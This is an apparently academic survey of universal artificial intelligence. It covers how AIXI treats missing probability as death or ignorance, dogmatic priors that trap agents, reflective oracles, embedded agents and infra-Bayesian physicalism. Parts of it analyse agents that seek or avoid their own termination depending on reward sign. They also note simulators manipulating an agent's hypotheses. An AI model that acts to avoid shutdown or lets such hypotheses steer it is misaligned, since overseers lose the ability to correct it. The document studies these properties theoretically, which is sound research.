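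Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choice, but here it can reverse the choice because death always has a reward of zero. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive, since dying is then worse than anything else that can happen, and seeks it if they are all negative. We can express AIXI's goal as a loss without changing its behaviour by setting each loss to minus the reward, but adding a constant to make all the losses positive gives the agent a reason to die.

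An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows how much the interpretation matters. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a one-half chance of stopping before giving the reward. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. As losses, the two rewards are −1 and −2, and adding 3 turns them into 2 and 1. The table gives each action's total expected loss if the agent always takes it.

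| Interpretation | Losses per step | Always safe | Always risky | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −1 and −2 | −1 | −2/3 | safe |
| Death | 2 and 1 | 2 | 1/3 | risky |
| Ignorance, worst case | −1 and −2 | −1 | −4/3 | risky |
| Ignorance, worst case | 2 and 1 | 2 | 5/3 | risky |

The last two rows use Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, on which a program that stops printing has merely failed to make further predictions. The agent then has a whole set of candidate probability measures instead of one. This set, the *core* of a semimeasure ν, contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. Each member assigns the probability that went missing after a history to some of the infinite continuations of that history. The agent judges a policy by the worst member:

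$$\text{expected loss} = \max_{P\,\in\,\mathrm{core}(\nu)} \mathbf{E}_P[\text{loss}]$$

This quantity corresponds to the Choquet integral, a way of averaging with probabilities that aren't additive. In the example, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the risky action can't do worse than the safe one. Adding a constant to all losses no longer changes which action is chosen, because every continuation is infinite and receives the constant at every step. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations would agree if a reward of 0 were also possible, since the worst continuation would then give a reward of 0 at every step.

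An informal companion essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, argues that the death interpretation is wrong in both directions. Percepts are most likely to stop after histories with short descriptions, many of which have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. A Cartesian agent could also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting the percepts to stop. For example, it might predict an endless black picture, as from a broken camera.

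Oddly, the death interpretation also makes agents more confident of their safety when they take risks and survive. Suppose an agent is comparing a risky environment with a safe version that gives the same relative probabilities to percepts but never stops. If the agent survives ten steps that would each have had a one-half chance of killing it in the risky environment, the odds shift towards the safe version by a factor of 1,024. Only the agent's death could count against the safe version, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it takes tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. An agent that never jumps off a cliff may still believe that the jump would kill it.

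The case for assuming the worst is weaker than the case for reading the missing probability as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter concede that not knowing what happens doesn't in itself justify expecting the worst. They suggest looking for a justified way to redistribute the missing probability, as Solomonoff's rescaling does by assigning it to programs that still make predictions. In favour of pessimism, the worst-case value can be approximated from below for suitable utility functions, whereas the value under the death interpretation generally can't be if some rewards are negative. A reader of the essay adds that an agent can't control what it knows nothing about, so those outcomes will probably be worse than the ones it controls. This argument supports expecting outcomes somewhat worse than usual, but not the worst possible ones.

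### Why good predictions do not guarantee good actions

Suppose an environment program imposes no loss if the agent's first action is to close the door, and a loss of 1 at every step forever if the agent leaves it open. A second program swaps the losses for the two actions and is one bit shorter, so it has twice the weight. If we consider only these two programs and the longer one is correct, the agent leaves the door open. It had given the resulting percept a probability of 1/3, so its log loss is about 1.6 bits. From then on it predicts every percept perfectly but still incurs the largest possible loss at every step.

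AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter use this gap to show how much damage a bad reference machine can do. They take any computable policy π, such as always leaving the door open, and construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They then define a new prior, which they call dogmatic, that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

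With ε = 0.01, the odds in favour of the punishing environment are 100 to 1. They never change while the agent follows π, because the two hypotheses predict the same percepts. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, deviating from π is worth at most 1/101, since only the ordinary mixture can give any reward afterwards. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects at least 0.01 from doing so, and it never learns that deviating would not have been punished.

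The change of prior would hardly matter for a predictor. The dogmatic prior gives every string of percepts at least 1/200 of the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it, so the extra log loss never exceeds 8 bits. But the same factor of 200 can cause an agent that acts to lose almost everything, for ever. Leike and Hutter conclude that nothing like the invariance theorem holds for AIXI's behaviour. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes that don't contain the mixture itself by pairing every environment with a punishing copy.

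AIXI can do badly even at a prediction task if it cares about later rewards. Suppose each correctly predicted bit earns a reward of 1, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on π by making it expect low future rewards if it deviates. AIXI then averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, expected later losses don't affect its choice, and it predicts well.

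AIXI is optimal by definition only in the sense that it gets the highest average reward over all environments when they are weighted by its own prior. Leike and Hutter show that the same agent can score close to the minimum when the environments are weighted by another universal prior. They also examine Pareto optimality, which requires that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this standard, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and punish other policies. Allowing only reference machines with short interpreters doesn't reliably exclude dogmatic priors, because a dogmatic machine's interpreter is short whenever the policy π is simple.

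Extra exploration can correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter discuss the agent BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every environment in the class, whichever reference machine it uses. But the best achievable value is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap satisfies the criterion once it acts as well as it can inside the trap. BayesExp also has to try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous, which makes it hard to recommend where safety matters.

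### Regret and hard-coded strings

If we exclude traps, so that the agent can always recover from a mistake, we can try to bound its regret relative to an agent that knows the true environment. This bound is weak under the universal prior because the prior includes large families of programs that differ only in a stored string.

Suppose a short program describes a room with a combination lock and is followed by a 20-bit code. There are about a million versions, one for each code, and together they have roughly the weight of the short program. If each wrong attempt adds 1 to the loss, an agent that knows everything except the code will make about 524,000 wrong attempts on average, while the competitor, which knows the code, will make none. Under log loss, an agent that predicts the lock's responses loses at most 20 bits by not knowing the code. Each extra bit in the code adds one bit to that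 limit but doubles the expected number of wrong attempts.

A possible remedy is to compare the agent with a competitor who knows the program for the room but not the code. In general, this means splitting each hypothesis's shortest description into a program and the data it reads, with the program as short as possible without noticeably lengthening the whole description. Hypotheses with the same program form one group, and the competitor knows only which group is correct. The bound becomes more informative because the comparison no longer penalizes the agent for failing to guess an arbitrary string.

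### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's class contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour in this way, so a world in which another AIXI reacts to the agent's moves may lie outside the class. If it does, Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, for two players, why adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve the problem. If we add the first player's best policy to the second player's hypotheses, the second player's beliefs change, and so may its best policy. The new policy may be missing from the first player's hypotheses, and adding it there may in turn change the first player's best policy. We need a class that already contains the best policies of agents who reason with it.

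Predicting actions and percepts together is not enough either. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that applies the universal prior to the whole interleaved sequence of its actions and percepts. This agent's own behaviour is still outside its hypothesis class, and it fails to learn from some incomputable sequences of actions and percepts.

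### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult it. Each question is whether a given machine, run on a given input, prints a 1 with probability greater than some number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

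The random answers prevent a paradox. A machine could query the oracle about whether the machine will print a 1 with probability greater than one half, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Either answer would be false if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle's rules permit a random answer in that case.

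Some machines never print anything, so the oracle has to assign the missing probability to an output. If a machine prints a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever, the oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5, which in effect selects one member of the core.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players who reason about the class. This solves a problem that Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy.

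Bayesian players who don't know the rules may explore too little, as the dogmatic prior shows. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts as if it were true. With this method, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given margin of a best response tends to 1 in any computable game. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, as are these strategies and the universal prior's predictions.

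### Universes that contain the agent

The players in these games still treat their own policies as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces environments with universes, programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The paper builds a suitable class of universes in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture over machines that can query the mixture's predictions. It proves that such an inductor exists for every suitable prior and that, with probability one, the inductor's predictions merge with those of any universe in its class.

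The inductor leaves out the probability of machines that never produce an answer, as the universal prior does, while a reflective oracle distributes it arbitrarily. But all agents using the inductor must share a prior, and they can't plan over an infinite future because each can ask only a limited number of questions per action. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning. With either device, a computable environment combined with suitable agents that use the device is a universe in the class, so the agents give positive weight to the world that contains them.

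*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also changes how the agent evaluates actions. The agent's hypotheses now predict its own actions too, so those actions count as evidence about which universe is real. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. An agent that considers the other player's choice independent of its own always expects a shorter sentence from defecting. But an agent that thinks the other player has a 90 per cent chance of making the same choice expects a sentence of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 years if it cooperates and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 years if it defects.

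Causal decision theorists would object that the agent's choice has no effect on the other player's, so the correlation shouldn't count. The paper argues that similar agents tend to act alike, and that the universal prior favours universes containing similar agents because one piece of code can describe several of them. That is a good reason to believe in the correlation, but a causal decision theorist can accept the correlation and still defect.

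Groups of these agents provably converge to a state in which each agent's policy is approximately optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs approximately match what happens. Their beliefs about actions that no agent takes may still be wrong. An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to find the policy that is best given its beliefs, and the counterexample again relies on dogmatic beliefs. The convergence result for agents using the inductor therefore requires the planning horizon to keep growing and the approximation errors to keep shrinking.

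A universe in this theory outputs the actions and percepts of one agent. A program that simulates a whole physical world must therefore still specify where that agent is, and the rewards still arrive as part of the percepts. Someone being trapped behind the fire door affects the agent's loss only if it changes a later percept.

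## Which computations a world runs, and why finer descriptions can always add more

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, removes the need for an address inside a simulated world by having a physicalist agent infer which computations a candidate world runs and whether its own source code, which it knows, is among them. A Cartesian agent instead tries to infer which program outputs its observations.

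### The case against bridge rules

Physicists call a theory simple when its equations are short, but those equations describe particles or quantum fields, not what a camera registers when it turns. A Cartesian agent therefore can't use the laws of physics as a hypothesis until it adds bridge rules, which translate fields into pixels and the agent's commands into movements of matter. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to specify than the laws do. They find this suspicious, because the reason for favouring short programs was the idea that the world follows simple laws, yet the agent's true hypothesis is not simple.

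Some implausible hypotheses also have short descriptions for a Cartesian agent. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy imagines somebody throwing a towel over the agent's camera, so that every pixel goes black. The agent might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then changes. A scientist would dismiss this immediately, but a Cartesian agent can't, because "all pixels are black" is a very short condition on a camera feed.

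The problem arises because the Cartesian agent's program already contains the camera's address, so the exception for black frames takes few extra bits. Suppose it adds 30 bits to the earlier 700-bit program, which has 300 bits of laws and a 400-bit address. The longer program has about a billionth of the original's weight, and no frame is evidence against it until the camera goes dark. A law of physics that made the same exception without an address would first have to single out this camera from everything else in the universe, which would take perhaps 400 more bits.

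Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would be highly uncertain about what happens after such events. That seems too strong for these figures, since an agent that gives a hypothesis odds of one in a billion hardly expects it to be true. But those odds are still far too high. An agent that multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its stakes could refuse to cover its camera because of one sufficiently terrible exception, and it would then never see the black frame that could refute the hypothesis.

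Kosoy also objects that Cartesian agents can't reason about their origins, but this is only partly right. People treat the fact that evolution explains their existence as evidence for the theory, and they use the theory to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it has nothing to explain. But an agent that uses the physics program can still predict resistance, because the program simulates whatever led up to the camera, including bacteria. The agent only lacks a reason to prefer worlds that are likely to produce agents like itself, except where such worlds happen to make its address shorter.

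### Computational universes and physical states

The theory starts with a finite set *R* of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A *computational universe* *y* assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. If *R* contains three programs that each print one bit, Γ contains eight universes. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which. Some programs run forever without printing anything, but Kosoy still lets *y* assign them an output because no observation could contradict it.

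A second finite set, Φ, contains the possible physical states, each of which may be a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, another in terms of atoms, and another in terms of quantum fields.

A *physicalist hypothesis* consists of Φ and a set Θ of joint beliefs about computations and physics. Each member θ of Θ assigns a probability to every pair (*y*, *x*) of a computational universe and a physical state. These probabilities may sum to less than one, as in a semimeasure, though at least one member must have a sum of exactly one. Θ also contains every mixture of its members, the limit of every convergent sequence of them, and everything obtained by lowering some of a member's probabilities. An agent with these beliefs evaluates a loss *f* by the worst member:

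$$\Theta(f)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_{y,x}\theta(y,x)\,f(y,x)$$

Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case rule for semimeasures works in much the same way.

The beliefs have to be joint to capture the links between the two parts. If a computer runs a program and displays the result, a sensible Θ gives zero probability to any pair in which the number on the screen differs from the program's output. If Θ contained no such links, the agent could learn nothing about computations from what it saw, and no computation could affect what it saw.

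The agent then assigns each hypothesis $\Theta_i$ a weight $\zeta(i)$, and the weights sum to one. Kosoy and Appel want these weights to favour simple hypotheses, as the universal prior does.

### The bridge transform on one program

Suppose a program prints either 0 or 1, and the physical state is the colour of a lamp. If the program prints 0, the lamp is red with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2. If it prints 1, the lamp is red with probability 0.3 and green with probability 0.7. The agent has no opinion about which output is correct. Does this world run the program?

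Kosoy's informal answer is that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output. Here the two distributions differ but overlap. We can split each of them into two equal parts:

$$(0.8,\,0.2)=\tfrac12(0.6,\,0.4)+\tfrac12(1,\,0)$$

$$(0.3,\,0.7)=\tfrac12(0.6,\,0.4)+\tfrac12(0,\,1)$$

So a machine could produce the lamp's behaviour by first tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine shows red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.4, without running the program. If it lands tails, the machine runs the program and shows red for 0 and green for 1.

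No machine could ignore the program more often than this. Whenever a machine ignores the program, it must treat the two outputs alike. It can therefore ignore the program and show red with probability at most 0.3, because red is no more probable than that when the output is 1. Likewise, it can ignore the program and show green with probability at most 0.2. These bounds add up to 0.5, which is the overlap of the two distributions, or one minus their total variation distance. The program is therefore unrealised with probability at most 0.5.

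This figure is only an upper limit. Another machine could run the program every time and then use random numbers to choose a colour with the right probabilities. The agent can't tell the two machines apart by the lamp.

The *bridge transform* extends this reasoning to any number of programs. It adds a third component to each pair (*y*, *x*), the set α of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The world has realised a program if every member of α gives that program the same output. In the lamp example, α is {0} or {1} if the program runs and {0, 1} if it doesn't. With two programs, α could also be {00, 11}. Something in the world then depends on whether the outputs agree but not on what they are, so neither program is fully realised.

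A joint belief θ about the triples (*y*, α, *x*) belongs to the transform, Br(Θ), if it passes two tests. It must give probability only to triples in which *y* is a member of α, since the facts can't exclude the correct mathematics. And for every function *s* from Γ to Γ, the following procedure must end with a member of Θ:

1. Replace each *y* by *s*(*y*), leaving α and *x* as they are.
2. Delete the probability of every triple in which *s*(*y*) is not in α.
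3. Add up what remains for each pair of *s*(*y*) and *x*, ignoring α.

If the physical facts don't rule out a change to the mathematics, the agent must still consider the result possible.

For the lamp, let *s* turn both outputs into 0. All the probability of the unrealised cases then moves to output 0, where Θ allows at most 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green. If *s* turns both outputs into 1, the limits are 0.3 and 0.7. Both pairs of limits apply to the unrealised cases, so these can have at most 0.3 for red and 0.2 for green, which again adds up to 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove the general rule for a single program with two outputs. If the two distributions are the same, the program may be entirely unrealised, and if they don't overlap, it certainly runs.

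The transform has to come before any averaging over hypotheses. Suppose that on one hypothesis the lamp is red for 0 and green for 1, and on another the colours are reversed. Each hypothesis implies that the program runs. If the agent gave them equal weight and averaged them first, either colour would have probability one half whatever the output, and the program might seem not to run at all. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, discard its Φ, and only then combine the results by weight:

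$$\sum_i \zeta(i)\,\mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

Here pr discards the physical state and keeps *y* and α. This also lets us combine hypotheses about tennis balls with hypotheses about quantum fields. They have different physical states, but after the transform they all concern the same computations.

### Why single distributions are not enough

Giving the agent ordinary probabilities might simplify the theory. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the program's two outputs, and believes the lamp is equally likely to be red or green whatever the program prints. Each of the four combinations of output and colour then has probability 1/4. The lamp doesn't depend on the program, so we would want the transform to allow for the possibility that the program isn't running.

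If the program were always unrealised, a function *s* that turns both outputs into 0 would move all the probability to output 0. This would give "0 and red" a probability of 1/2, but the agent's only belief allows 1/4. The only distribution with total probability 1 that passes the test is the one in which the program always runs. Kosoy says that for ordinary probabilities the transform more or less makes every program run all the time. By assigning the output a probability, the agent already treats it as a fact that the world must match. Likewise, a physicalist agent that is certain what 2 + 2 equals will find that every universe runs 2 + 2.

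To avoid this, the agent must have a set of beliefs that assign different probabilities to the output, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It must also be uncertain in this way about its own future actions, because it can't compare two actions if its beliefs already fix how likely it is to take each one.

A more general reason to use sets is that an agent inside the universe can't store a complete description of it, so its hypotheses have to be able to describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy told Filan about an agent that understands the even-numbered bits of a sequence but not the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian agent might assume that the odd bits are fair coin tosses. If they aren't, its weights may shift for the wrong reasons, and it may fail to learn even the pattern in the even bits. If the agent instead uses a set that contains every possible behaviour of the odd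 bits, it can count on doing at least as well as in the set's worst case. The drawback is the pessimism of a worst-case rule, which had only modest support in the earlier discussion of missing probability.

The example of 2 + 2 also raises a doubt about whether realised computations are a feature of the world. If every belief of an agent includes some mathematical fact, the transform counts that fact as realised everywhere, so which computations are realised seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself part of the universe. Once it has learned the fact, its memory is a physical record of it, and anybody who knows this should agree that the universe now contains the fact. This reply works for worlds that contain the agent, but the transform also counts the fact as realised on hypotheses in which the agent never exists and so could have left no such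 record. The error matters little to the agent's choices, which make no difference in those worlds, but it would matter to anybody who wanted an objective list of what a universe computes.

### How the agent finds itself

Let *G* be the agent's source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. The set *R* includes the computation *G*(*h*) for every history *h*. A world contains the agent with history *h* if it realises *G*(*h*).

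Suppose *h* ends with the agent at the fire door seeing smoke, and *G*(*h*) is either "close the door" or "leave it open". The agent compares what a hypothesis implies about the physical world in each case. If the physical world is the same either way, the hypothesis gives no reason to think that this agent ever sees smoke. If the two cases have nothing in common, the agent certainly sees smoke in that world. Intermediate cases work like the lamp example. An agent that has seen smoke knows that the true world runs *G* on that history, which is how observations count as evidence.

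The agent can obtain *G* by quining, a programming technique that lets a program produce its own code, so it doesn't need the 400 bits that the Cartesian agent used to know where to look. As Kosoy and Appel put it, a physicalist agent knows that it is a manifestation of *G* rather than just any object in the universe. The towel also becomes harmless, because a hypothesis in which physics changes when this agent sees a black frame has to specify the agent, which adds about the length of *G*. Mu loses the advantage that its simulation's short bridge rule gave it with Kappa, though Kosoy and Appel don't claim that such attacks become impossible.

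One check on the definition is to translate ordinary Cartesian environments into physicalist hypotheses. The translation treats each possible policy of the agent as a computational universe and each complete sequence of actions and observations as a physical state. If the agent sees smoke and closes the door, the sequence records that response but not how the agent would have responded to a clear corridor. The translation therefore leaves open every policy that closes the door on seeing smoke, whatever the policy does in a clear corridor. In general, the computations that must be realised are exactly the agent's responses along the history that occurs. The Cartesian and physicalist descriptions no longer match if something in the environment simulates the agent on a history that never happens, because the physicalist theory counts the simulation as a real experience.

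Unlike in UDASSA, in this theory a world either realises *G*(*h*) or doesn't, and there is no further fact about how many times it does so. Running *G*(*h*) eighty times is the same as running it once. Kosoy considers two servers that run the same AI in different rooms, then two in the same room, and then a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one. The computer two atoms thick poses no puzzle in this theory, because splitting it or removing a layer doesn't change which computations the world realises. If one copy sees a red room and another sees a green one, they have different histories, and the world realises both.

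Worlds that don't contain the agent don't affect its decisions, because nothing it does makes a difference there. Suppose two hypotheses each have weight 0.5, but *G* runs with probability 0.9 on one and 0.01 on the other. If the agent's choice changes the loss by 1 wherever *G* runs, the first hypothesis contributes 0.45 to the difference in expected loss and the second contributes 0.005. Theories that explain the agent's existence therefore have more influence on its decisions, which is the advantage that Kosoy found missing in Cartesian agents. A world that runs every possible computation also usually has little influence, because everything happens there whatever the agent does.

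### What a finer description can add

There may be more to the lamp than its colour. Suppose a memory cell beside the lamp stores the program's output. The following table describes the same world at three levels of detail.

| Physical states | Probabilities if the output is 0 | Probabilities if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program is unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp is present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
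| Red; green | 0.8; 0.2 | 0.3; 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Red, cell 0; green, cell 0; red, cell 1; green, cell 1 | 0.8; 0.2; 0; 0 | 0; 0; 0.3; 0.7 | 0 |

All three descriptions are correct and agree wherever they overlap. The first includes nothing that depends on the program. In the last, no physical state is possible under both outputs, so the program certainly runs. Someone who knew only the colours could not have inferred this or ruled it out.

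Adding detail can never raise the figure in the last column. When we merge two fine states into a coarse one, the overlap at the coarse level is at least the sum of the two overlaps at the fine level. For red, the coarse overlap is 0.3, but the fine states "red, cell 0" and "red, cell 1" have an overlap of 0 each. Kosoy and Appel prove the general statement. If *t* is a function that takes each fine state to its coarse counterpart, then

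$$t\bigl(\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\bigr)\subseteq \mathrm{Br}\bigl(t(\Theta)\bigr)$$

where applying *t* to a set of beliefs means translating every physical state in them. The left side transforms the fine description and then forgets the detail. The right side forgets the detail first, and allows at least as many possibilities.

Some details reveal no computations. Suppose the finer description also says whether a speck of dust is to the left or right of the lamp, and each side has probability one half regardless of the program's output and the lamp's colour. The overlap of 0.3 for red splits into 0.15 and 0.15, the 0.2 for green splits into 0.1 and 0.1, and the total remains 0.5. More generally, if one can generate the fine state from the coarse one without running any more programs, the extra detail does not change beliefs about realised computations.

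An agent can also refine a hypothesis by narrowing its beliefs while keeping the same physical states. Suppose it knows only that the chance of red is between 0.5 and 0.8 if the output is 0, and between 0.3 and 0.6 if the output is 1. The chance could be 0.55 in both cases, so the program may be entirely unrealised. If the agent then learns that the chances are exactly 0.8 and 0.3, the limit falls to 0.5. Learning more never creates new possibilities, because if $\Theta_1\subseteq\Theta_2$, then $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_1)\subseteq\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_2)$.

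Together these results explain why the transform never rules out that a computation is running. For any description of the world, there is a finer one that agrees with it completely and contains a trace of some further program, as the memory cell did. Forgetting the trace must lead back to something the coarse description allowed, so the coarse description must already allow for the program's running. Formally, if a belief in Br(Θ) gives probability to a triple (*y*, α, *x*), replacing α with any smaller set that still contains *y* gives another belief in Br(Θ). The smallest such set is {*y*}, which realises every program in *R*.

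The agent can thus be certain that a program runs but never that it doesn't. Kosoy gave Filan the example that quantum fields might consist of something smaller, which encodes a great deal of human suffering that nobody has noticed. No experiment at the level of quantum fields would rule this out. The next section explains how this leads to the monotonicity principle for loss functions, and describes the revised transform that *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduced in 2025 to avoid that principle.

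Detail too fine for the camera to register doesn't affect log loss. It can still matter to a physicalist agent, because two worlds that look the same to the camera may run different computations. So an agent that predicts well may have almost no idea how much computation its world contains.

Kosoy and Appel's rule seems right as an account of what evidence can prove, since no finite set of observations excludes hidden structure, but it is less convincing as a complete account of belief. A person who finds no reason to think that a lamp computes the digits of pi will consider it unlikely, whereas the original transform alone puts no upper limit on that probability. Any such judgement must come from the beliefs in Θ and the weights ζ, and finer descriptions can only add to the computations that these imply must run.

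### Does the universal prior already contain physicalism?

Although the universal prior dominates every computable alternative, an AIXI-like agent may have difficulty learning physicalism by itself, even if physicalism is a better way to think. Kosoy and Appel grant that, for an agent whose loss depends only on its own experiences, physicalism amounts to Cartesian reasoning with an unusual prior. But that prior takes a long description. It has to specify which experiences a world gives the agent, which depends on which computations count as the agent, and this requires *G*. If a world may contain several different histories of the agent, the prior also has to include the loss function.

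AIXI is incomputable, so it has no finite source code, and a hypothesis that includes its code would be infinitely long. Computable agents have finite code, but a capable one can't have short code. Kosoy and Appel measure an agent's intelligence as the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent, where simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. If the agent's code has *k* bits, the probability of drawing its own policy is about $2^{-k}$ or more, so its intelligence is at most about *k* bits.

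Suppose an agent's code *G* has a million bits and can't be shortened. With 300 bits of laws, the physicalist hypothesis then has 1,000,300 bits, compared with 700 for the Cartesian hypothesis, which consists of the physics program and an address. Dominance still guarantees that the agent's log loss exceeds that of the physicalist predictor by at most about a million bits. That is a small amount for a camera that delivers 4 billion bits a second, if the data distinguish the two hypotheses. But the hypotheses may agree on nearly every frame and differ mainly about events such as a black screen, in which case the Cartesian one keeps its advantage. The physicalist hypothesis could save bits by copying *G* from the simulated hardware instead of storing it, but it would then need an address for the hardware, which physicalism was supposed to make unnecessary.

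The reverse translation also uses *G*, so a highly intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to the idea that it stands outside the physical world. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's own source code, so that using the code adds nothing to a hypothesis's length. The two views would then have roughly equal weight, at least for an agent that cares only about its own experiences.

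Kosoy later qualified the argument, telling Filan that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism if they have access to a computer that can run a short version of their code. Her example is AIXI with a computer that has a halting oracle. AIXI is a short program on this computer, so a hypothesis can refer to it in a few bits. She was still somewhat confused about how far this goes. Even if it works, she thinks the physicalist theory is needed to predict what such an agent will come to believe, since its best hypothesis would look nothing like the one its designers had in mind.

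### A universal prior over physicalist hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel did not define a counterpart of the universal prior for their own hypotheses, and listed this as an open problem. The gap affects their main argument, that a physicalist hypothesis needs no bits for bridge rules, because the hypothesis still has to specify how physical states depend on computations, including the agent's. Filan asked how much work this takes. Kosoy answered that the prior should allow every possible link and let the agent learn which ones hold. That is a reasonable start, but describing the links still takes some bits in whatever language the prior uses. Until somebody chooses the language, we can't say how many of the 400 bits the agent saves.

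In the interview, Kosoy thought a suitable prior would not be hard to construct. One could start with Solomonoff's definition and replace its machines with machines that consult an oracle whose answers are completely uncertain, so that each machine generates a set of distributions instead of one.

She has since sketched a more specific version. Each hypothesis is a machine with access to two computational universes, the true one *y* and a rival *y*′, as well as random bits and bits to which the agent assigns no probabilities. The machine decides whether the physical facts exclude the rival. It may exclude *y*′ only if it has looked up at least one program to which *y* and *y*′ assign different outputs. A world can thus settle a mathematical question only by running a computation that bears on it. These machines produce α directly, without mentioning physical states. This is consistent with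 the bridge transform, which yields nothing new about computations when applied again with α itself as the physical state. Φ may therefore be dispensable. The sketch does not include a theorem on dominance or a comparison with the length of bridge rules.

A true counterpart of the universal prior would also have to cover infinitely many programs, while Kosoy and Appel's definitions assume finite sets. Extending them is difficult because taking a limit may change whether a program runs. Suppose a lamp's brightness is 0.5 if a program prints 0 and 0.5 + 1/*n* if it prints 1. For every *n*, the two cases are different physical states and the program certainly runs, but in the limit they are the same state and the program may not run. In 2023 Kosoy proposed handling infinite sets of programs by tracking which outputs depend on which others and requiring each to depend on only finitely many.

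Quantum physics presents another difficulty, because a quantum system has no ordinary probability distribution over complete states. Kosoy proposes giving every measurable quantity a value with its usual quantum probability and leaving the correlations between the quantities completely uncertain. The worst case for the agent is then a universe that runs as few computations as possible. She expects this to reproduce the standard predictions with a single world and no branching. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the proposal with examples and theorems, but describes the underlying framework as "still somewhat tentative".

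Kosoy now prefers the name "formal computational realism", which she considers closer to academic philosophers' terms. She adds that one can even see the theory as a rejection of physicalism, since it implies that a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computable mathematics. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) likewise presents the theory as the view that a thing exists if the universe instantiates the right computation. It names the lack of a learning theory as the largest remaining gap. Physicalist agents have no counterpart of the universal prior's regret bound. Kosoy expects at least a simple bound: if some experiment reveals which world the agent is in, and the agent loses almost nothing by performing it, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

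## Loss functions defined on realised computations

A physicalist agent may care whether anyone is trapped behind a fire door, but its hypotheses might not describe the world in terms of people and doors. A loss function defined on arrangements of people and doors doesn't apply to a hypothesis about quantum fields. This problem, in which an agent's values use concepts that are absent from its best physics, is called an ontological crisis.

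Kosoy and Appel reject adding to each hypothesis a translation from its physical states into the terms of the agent's values. The translation would be another bridge rule, with the same weaknesses as the rules that link a world to a camera. If an agent values paperclips and a hypothesis already contains the translation from physics to paperclips, it takes only a few more bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. Simulators could also arrange the microscopic details of their own world so that a very short translation turns those details into a picture of ours, which would give the simulators' hypothesis extra weight.

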